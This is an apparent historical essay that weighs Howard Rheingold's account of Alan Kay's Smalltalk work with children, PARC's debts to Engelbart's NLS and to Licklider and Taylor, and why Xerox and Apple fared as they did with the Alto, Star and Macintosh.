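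| The child types | What happens | Length of Joe's sides | Joe's tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| joe ← box | The computer makes a new box, names it Joe and draws it | 50 | 0° |
| joe grow 100 | Joe is erased, enlarged by 100 and drawn again | 150 | 0° |
| joe turn 45 | Joe is erased, turned right by 45 degrees and drawn again | 150 | 45° |

A box erases itself by drawing the same square again in white, but the child does not have to know this. If the child makes a second box, Ann, and tells it to grow by 50, Ann's sides will be 100 long and Joe will not change. The child can also add a new message to the class, such as "rotate", which repeats a turn of 10 degrees 72 times. Both Joe and Ann can then rotate. The class works like Sketchpad's master drawing, except that it supplies behavior as well as shape.

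### The pupils' programs

In the summer of 1973 the group was ready to try Smalltalk on children, but no one in it knew anything about working with them. They recruited Goldberg and Steve Weyer, who had worked with children at Stanford. Goldberg began by copying LOGO. The children got the turtle to draw pictures, but Kay saw little happening beyond "surface effects". He wanted them to make tools, which they began to do after Goldberg introduced Joe.

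The pupils, from Jordan Middle School and other Palo Alto schools, used Altos running Smalltalk, which the group called interim Dynabooks. Four of the twelve-year-olds met twice a week for an hour and a half to two hours with a thirteen-year-old teacher. Lisa gave her box a lid that opened when a player guessed a secret number. Susan wrote a class of polygons, with a menu for changing their size or number of sides. Kathy made rockets that took off and landed. She didn't need trigonometry, because each rocket had a turtle that tracked its own position and heading. Dennis wrote a version of Spacewar in which two players steered ships from the keyboard and fired torpedoes. Kay had imagined Beth doing much the same kind of programming in 1972.

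Other children made tools that adults might have used. Marion Goldeen, twelve, wrote a painting program, and Steve Putz, fifteen, wrote a program for designing electronic circuits. The children also changed the system itself. They disliked the quotation mark that Smalltalk used to single out a word, so they used the font editor to replace it with a small pointing hand.

In his 1977 *Scientific American* article, *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer*, Kay described how children moved from painting to programming. They began by painting and drawing straight lines with the pointer. Then they discovered that a program could make pictures too complex to draw by hand. From this they learned that the picture on the screen was only one version of what they had made, and that the description in the computer's memory was the more important one. Similarly, an adult artist first made the kinds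 of designs he was used to making on paper, and later made some that he could not have made on paper.

By the time of the Xerox PARC report, the group had worked with over 100 students and had more than fifty hours of videotape and records of every key the students pressed. These are good evidence of what the children did, including where they had difficulty. Children who wanted to draw a train, for instance, had trouble seeing it as a set of rectangles and circles, and then trouble putting the parts back together.

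The group most wanted to know whether the children would "think more powerfully, more flexibly" about other things, but it left that evaluation for later. It expected such a change to appear "if there is anything to our suppositions at all". Rheingold is less careful when he writes that children using LOGO were automatically practicing "skills that would generalize to other parts of their lives", as if this were already established.

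### How far the results went

Kay later gave a much more sober account, writing that the successes were real but "not as general as we thought". Children from Palo Alto were hardly typical, and the group had paid more attention to its successes than to its difficulties. He suspected that about 5 percent of people take naturally to any given pursuit, and that most of those who could eventually learn it do not find it natural.

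Kay noticed the problem in the spring of 1974, when he taught Smalltalk to twenty PARC employees who were not programmers. They got through the first lessons faster than the children had, but when one of them suggested making a simple card file, none of them could do it, even after Kay had shown them how. He counted seventeen ideas in his own short program that were not obvious.

Goldberg responded by giving children forms on which they could plan a program in plain English before writing it in Smalltalk. Kay thought these worked very well. But Goldberg pointed out that it was hard to claim success if only some of the children succeeded and doing so took the greatest effort from them and their teachers.

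Kay also came to doubt that programming improves thinking in general. He had met hundreds of programmers in thirty years and could see "no discernable influence of programming on their general ability to think well". He still wanted children to learn it, as they learn literature or mathematics, but over several years and together with other subjects. His remark about programmers is an impression, not a study, and adults who program for a living differ from children who make their own games. Still, his doubts are more persuasive because he had good reason to want programming to improve thinking. Rheingold's chapter mentions none of these doubts, although Kay had run into the card-file problem a decade before it came out.

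By the end of 1975, Kay felt the idea of a Dynabook for children was "slowly dimming out" as professional needs took over. In January 1976 he took the group away for three days and asked for a fresh start, with a new machine and a new language. Others wanted a faster Smalltalk that could handle bigger problems. Kay admired the one Ingalls later designed, but thought his own original goal of a medium in which children could both read and write was still unmet.

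In *Tracing the Dynabook*, a doctoral thesis in education, Maxwell (2006) argues that the personal computer began as an educational idea. The industry took up two of its results, the graphical interface and object-oriented programming, while Smalltalk changed from a platform for educational research into a tool for software developers. The educational vision was "largely forgotten", which Maxwell blames on the volume of later talk about e-learning and the Web. That may explain why few people went back to it, but by Kay's account the decline began inside his own group, long before the Web existed. Maxwell also thinks Kay's vision is in many ways more compelling than anything that came after it, but Kay's own experience suggests that it was harder to carry out than such praise implies.

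### Kay's warnings and Rheingold's forecast

Kay already had doubts about computers in education when he wrote the 1977 article. In passages that Rheingold quotes at length, he warned readers not to expect the personal computer to revolutionize education "just because it could". Similar predictions for the telephone, film, radio and television had not come true, and millions of uneducated people could already use a public library but did not. Kay thought that a computer, like a book, could do a great deal for a person or society that had already decided education was essential.

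Kay also worried about simulation. People who use a simulation are tempted to dwell on its resemblance to the real thing and ignore the differences. Beth's sun might look right on the screen but follow the wrong law. Kay thought it more serious that people put their faith in any "agency that is not completely understood". Some organizations were basing their decisions on computer models or, worse, adopting decisions the models produced, and he found this "profoundly disturbing" given how poor the models were.

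Kay said children had helped the group find a rule for individual users, which was to automate the materials but not the work. Someone who likes drawing should program a new set of paints and still do the drawing, and someone who likes music should make a new instrument rather than a player piano.

Rheingold expected artificial intelligence to become part of the Dynabook. He predicted that the machine would "actively find the knowledge appropriate for the task of the moment" and put it in a form that suited each user. A child could tell the library that she wondered how it felt to be a whale, and it would show her. He wrote that once machines were smart enough to communicate with eight-year-olds, the question would shift from how to make computers easy to use to what people would do with that kind of power. In Kay's 1972 story, Jimmy writes a small program to search the library and keeps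 getting distracted by other interesting things. Whether Rheingold's machine would break the children's rule depends on whether looking things up is part of the work, as it seems to have been for Jimmy.

### After PARC

At the start of chapter 11, Rheingold writes that Kay has the resources and the track record "to make you believe he'll do it". By the end, Rheingold is less sure. At Atari, Kay had a handpicked team, strict secrecy and a budget rumored to be between $50 million and $100 million. Rheingold calls Atari the first institution where Kay played a significant role without making any breakthroughs, and suggests that an inspiring member of a team is not necessarily a good leader. Kay himself recalled that he had started the Learning Research Group because he lacked some of the temperaments needed "to completely finish an idea".

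By 1984 Kay was at Apple and hadn't produced anything as tangible as Smalltalk for several years. When Rheingold asked what people made of this, Taylor could only guess at Kay's feelings: "I would imagine that he feels more than a little frustrated."

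## Did the Alto realize Licklider's and Engelbart's ideas?

Rheingold thought that PARC had turned the hopes of the 1960s into working machines. He called Taylor's office, his Alto and the laboratory around him "functioning examples of what the augmentation community dreamed about decades ago". He also reported that Taylor believed personal computing grew directly out of the time-sharing research Licklider had started. After Licklider died in 1990, Taylor's laboratory at DEC reprinted Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) and the paper the two men wrote together, *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), under the title *In Memoriam*.

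The claim that the Alto descended from Licklider's and Engelbart's ideas could mean that the same people did the work, that the Alto had the same parts as Engelbart's system, or that its builders had the same aims as Licklider and Engelbart. The claim is strongest about the people and weakest about the aims.

### The people who moved to PARC

In April 2001, Kay wrote in a letter to Matthias Mueller-Prove, who had asked about the history of such systems, that "almost everyone at PARC came from ARPA". This fits only the computer researchers, since PARC also employed physicists. Kay added that the ARPA groups had exchanged ideas so freely that their history is difficult to pin down, which is a reason to distrust any account that traces a single line of influence.

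Engelbart's staff moved to PARC in two waves. Bardini and Friedewald report in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) that Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, both central to creating NLS, left for PARC in 1970 or 1971. Most of the others went around 1976, when SRI replaced Engelbart as director of his laboratory. Engelbart put the total at about fourteen in the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994). In an account from the Bootstrap Institute, his later organization, he recalled that another twenty or more had no chance to go.

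Most of the fourteen therefore arrived too late to shape the Alto, which first ran in 1973, but they could contribute more to the Star. Engelbart believed that four of them had led the work on the Star's applications, network, hardware and operating system.

### What PARC took from NLS

According to Kay's letter, one of PARC's first projects had the working title "Implementing NLS On A Minicomputer", so PARC was trying early on to reproduce Engelbart's system and not only his mouse. Bill Duvall, who had worked on NLS at SRI, produced what Kay called a "fabulous version" on a Nova minicomputer with PARC's first bit-mapped display.

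Engelbart remembered feeling unwelcome on his few visits to PARC. Former colleagues told him that PARC was taking the mouse but that there was "an explicit antipathy about NLS". On one visit, people showed him their electronic mail as if it were new, although it could do less than the mail his laboratory had used since 1970.

Larry Tesler remembered it differently. He told IEEE Spectrum that most of PARC's programmers liked the SRI interface and glared at anyone who suggested changing it. Tesler disliked that interface, so he had no reason to exaggerate its popularity. He was also at PARC, while Engelbart was repeating what others had told him. Kay's letters suggest that the staff were divided between those who liked Engelbart's style of document and those who preferred to work on desktop publishing.

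Tesler had seen a private demonstration of NLS in 1968. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler, part 1 of 3* (2016), he says he was "blown away by the power of it" and "aghast at the usability of it". Users held a three-button mouse in the right hand and pressed combinations of five keys with the left. They first gave a command, such as "delete", and then pointed at the text. The command put the system into a mode, which determined what each key did. A user who began an insertion and then pressed J to scroll, without canceling the insertion, typed a J into the text.

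Experts could work very fast this way. But when Tesler taught the system to a newly hired secretary, she had a lot of trouble with the mouse and the keys. He proposed reversing the order, so that people selected the text first and then said what to do with it. If they selected the wrong words, they could select again. He calculated that this would halve the number of actions in editing. At first, he recalled, Kay was almost the only person who agreed with him.

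Tesler's approach eventually won. According to Bardini and Friedewald, PARC redesigned Engelbart's system around "user-friendliness", dropping modes and using a mouse and an ordinary keyboard. Engelbart saw no sense in that combination.

Other parts of the Alto and its software came from elsewhere. Clark's LINC was an earlier computer for one person, and Kay drew on Sketchpad, Simula and LOGO. In his letter, Kay also credits the RAND Corporation with JOSS, an early language for nonprogrammers, and GRAIL, a pen-operated system. Some of this work had ARPA's support, so it belongs to the community Rheingold describes, but it does not descend from Engelbart. Even the origin of cut and paste is uncertain. Tesler had been pasting up catalogs for a free university in Palo Alto, and he could not remember whether he thought of doing it on a computer before or after he saw NLS.

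### Licklider and Taylor's shared models

In their 1968 paper, Licklider and Taylor defined communication as "cooperative modeling". They began by arguing that it is more than sending and receiving information, since two tape recorders can play to each other without communicating. People, they argued, understand a subject through a mental model that only they can inspect. To find out whether they agree, they have to put their models where others can see and change them, as they do when they sketch a diagram in a meeting.

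If two people's models have the same structure and differ only in some values, communication brings the values together. If the structures differ, at least one person has to rebuild a model, which is harder. A computer could help with both because it can run a model on a screen, where everyone can change an assumption and see what follows. Licklider and Taylor suspected that telephone conferences were worse than meetings because callers could not make and change a model together, not because they could not see one another's faces.

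Licklider and Taylor's example was a team meeting at Engelbart's laboratory. The participants sat around a square of tables, five to a side, with six television monitors in the middle. Each speaker's outline appeared on the monitors, and the speaker could call up the files it referred to. Anyone could use a nearby mouse to move a pointer visible to everyone. Rheingold writes as if people could already look through a speaker's files while he was talking. Licklider and Taylor expected this from a future version with a screen for each person, although they describe it in the present tense in one caption.

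Licklider and Taylor's estimate that the group did a week's work in two days was an impression. They did not compare the meeting with a similar one held without a computer. Taylor's office was also paying for Engelbart's research.

Licklider and Taylor also wanted to connect the half-dozen existing groups of time-sharing users through the ARPAnet, a network of fourteen computers that ARPA was then planning. They expected the network to produce communities "not of common location, but of common interest".

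PARC later had something like this, with staff forming dozens of clubs on the network. John Warnock told IEEE Spectrum that he and about six colleagues had designed Interpress, a set of rules for describing pages to printers, almost entirely by electronic mail. They lived in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and two parts of California, and met in one room only twice. He thought mail had helped because strong personalities mattered less in it. But there could be too much of it. Warren Teitelman came back after a week away to find 600 messages.

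But mail is not a shared model. The nearest thing at PARC to Engelbart's meeting was the Co-Lab, a conference room with projection screens and half a dozen linked computers, which was still an experiment in 1985. Rheingold exaggerates when he says Licklider and Taylor's list of future network services could have described PARC "from life". PARC had the editing and communication programs on the list, but his chapter doesn't show that it had the investment guidance or tax counseling.

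### A computer for each person

In 1968 Licklider and Taylor did not expect personal computers to provide any of this. "Such systems cannot be developed in small ways on small machines," they wrote. Two years later Taylor was urging PARC's engineers to build small, linked machines.

The paper's arithmetic may explain why he could change his mind. Licklider and Taylor put one person's share of a processor at $5 an hour. The cost of processing had halved at least every two years for two decades, so three more halvings would bring the share down to about 63 cents in six years. They used this to argue that people would be able to afford time-sharing. But the main reason to share a processor was its price, and that reason would disappear if the price kept falling.

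Engelbart stayed with the shared machine. Everyone who used NLS worked on the same computer, so the system could send someone a document just by telling them where it was. Users could also submit documents to the Journal, a permanent, indexed record that grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years. When the Smithsonian's interviewer mentioned the Alto's network, Engelbart replied, "But it wasn't shared stuff." This was too harsh, since the Interpress designers worked together over a network. But they did so by sending one another messages, whereas Engelbart wanted people to work inside a common body of linked documents.

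Like PARC, other groups passed over this part of NLS. Bardini and Friedewald found that the system's mail and Journal never spread beyond Engelbart's laboratory, partly because ARPAnet users already had simpler mail programs.

### Training or ease of use

Engelbart disagreed with PARC most about how much people should have to learn. He wanted to help diplomats, executives and scientists with problems too complex to handle unaided, and he expected their organizations to change along with their tools. In 1972 he tried this on his own staff, dividing them into four groups that had to meet at least two hours a week to discuss themselves and the laboratory. The experiment led to complaints about his leadership, and Bardini and Friedewald treat it as part of the laboratory's collapse.

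Engelbart compared easy-to-use computers to tricycles. A bicycle is harder to learn, but if people had cared only about ease, they would all still be riding tricycles. When an interviewer for Invisible Revolution's *Ease Of Use* told him that many people credited him with inventing ease of use, he answered that the idea "has just plagued me".

The comparison shows that a difficult skill can be worth learning, but not that NLS was worth the difficulty. If Tesler's calculation was right, the easier method to learn also took fewer actions, so at least some of the effort of learning NLS was wasted. Engelbart's point is stronger for features with no equivalent on paper. For example, NLS could collapse a long document to its headings and let people rearrange it from there. One of his best programmers at first refused to think that way, but was converted once he tried it.

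Kay was designing for children too, so he could not rely on long professional training, but he did not want to stop at what was easy. In a 1998 letter, he praised Martin Luther as an early designer of user interfaces. Luther started with the German that people knew, rather than trying to teach them Latin, and reworked it until it could be used for religious argument. Kay wanted computers to start with what people already knew and then help them grow. By 1995 he thought the industry had done only the first. It had copied an interface that his group had kept simple for children, and he compared the result to a bicycle with training wheels that nobody knew were there.

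Licklider set a different test in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems, fast enough to keep up with their thinking. He pointed out that under batch processing, a commander who asked a computer for advice would get the printout after the battle. The Alto was fast enough for writing, drawing and much programming. It did less to help people formulate problems, since a text editor does not suggest which question to ask. The children's simulations in Smalltalk came closest to giving that help.

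### The Star and Xerox's failure to profit

Altos reached Congress and the White House staff, but the public could not buy one. Xerox announced the Alto's commercial successor, the Star, in April 1981. By Rheingold's figures, it cost about $16,000. Xerox sold it as part of an office system whose machines shared mail, printing and files, so it kept more of the 1968 idea than a standalone computer would have. Rheingold writes that hardly anyone outside a few test sites understood what this meant.

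Rheingold gives several reasons why Xerox failed to turn PARC's lead into a business. Its marketing managers did not make products from the prototypes quickly enough. Its top managers did not understand what they had, and McColough, who had founded PARC, was no longer in charge. The world was also not ready, because in 1981 many office workers did not yet think of their work as handling information, and few networks existed to carry messages between them. Rheingold compares this to having cars without roads or service stations.

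These reasons conflict. If the Star came too early in 1981, a faster Xerox would have released its computer to buyers who were even less ready. It is still fair to call Xerox slow. Until 1976 it had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products, and that August it rejected a proposal to mass-produce a new version of the Alto. Tesler then spent a year taking the Notetaker, a portable computer from PARC, to Xerox executives around the country. They promised to buy thousands if some other executive agreed, but never held the meeting that would have settled it. An earlier product might have sold badly, but Xerox would have learned what customers wanted and what they would pay.

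Xerox did profit from PARC in another way, which Rheingold's chapter leaves out. According to IEEE Spectrum, the laser printer alone repaid the company's investment in PARC's first decade, with interest. Xerox was slow here too. In 1972 it refused to bid for an order of five printers because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs, and it did not release a product until 1977. But a laser printer was built on a copier, and Xerox already knew how to sell copiers, which probably explains the printer's success better than any difference in the quality of the research.

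### Apple and the hobbyists

Steve Jobs of Apple visited PARC in 1979, and Tesler showed him the Alto. By then Tesler had met some of Apple's engineers and been impressed. When he told Taylor that PARC did not have all the smart people, Taylor said to hire the others. Tesler replied that there were hundreds of them, and decided then to leave. He joined Apple in 1980. In 1983 Apple released the Lisa, which had a mouse, a bit-mapped screen and windows, for around $10,000. In 1984 it released the Macintosh, which was smaller and cheaper and had the same kind of interface. Rheingold says the Macintosh "revolutionized the personal computer market".

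Rheingold's list of what the Lisa took from PARC includes only features for one person looking at one screen, not shared files or mail. Apple therefore brought the public closer to the Alto than to the communities that Licklider, Taylor and Engelbart had wanted.

The market came from the hobbyists. The Altair and the first Apple were only kits, but people bought them for themselves. Kay wrote in his letter that most hobbyists and computer companies had "either a very limited vision, or no vision at all", and that their early machines had neither a network nor a graphic interface. This is a fair description of the machines, but PARC had not made a computer ordinary people could afford. The hobbyists' companies could sell to individuals, and by the early 1980s they were also hiring PARC's staff. Charles Simonyi, who had been in charge of the Alto's word processor, went to Microsoft, which had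 started by supplying software for the Altair.

### Taylor's and Rheingold's later judgements

Taylor told Rheingold in 1983 that the technology was "only halfway built". He thought it might take another ten or twenty years of hard work before networked communities affected most people. In 1968 he and Licklider had hoped that such communities could reach a critical size in as little as six years, if everyone joined in. They also asked whether being on line would be "a privilege or a right", and warned that the network could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity if only some people had access.

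Rheingold ended chapter 10 with a smaller worry, that it would be "a sad irony" if people made the world too complicated to manage and did not notice that their own inventions could help. In 1994, the year Engelbart told the Smithsonian about PARC's antipathy, Rheingold still presented PARC as Engelbart's heir. In his 1998 article for the Institute of Noetic Sciences, he expressed doubts about the tools he had praised.

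Rheingold went back to Taylor, Kay and Engelbart for the 2000 edition and also interviewed Brenda Laurel and Avron Barr, two of the younger people he had written about in 1985.
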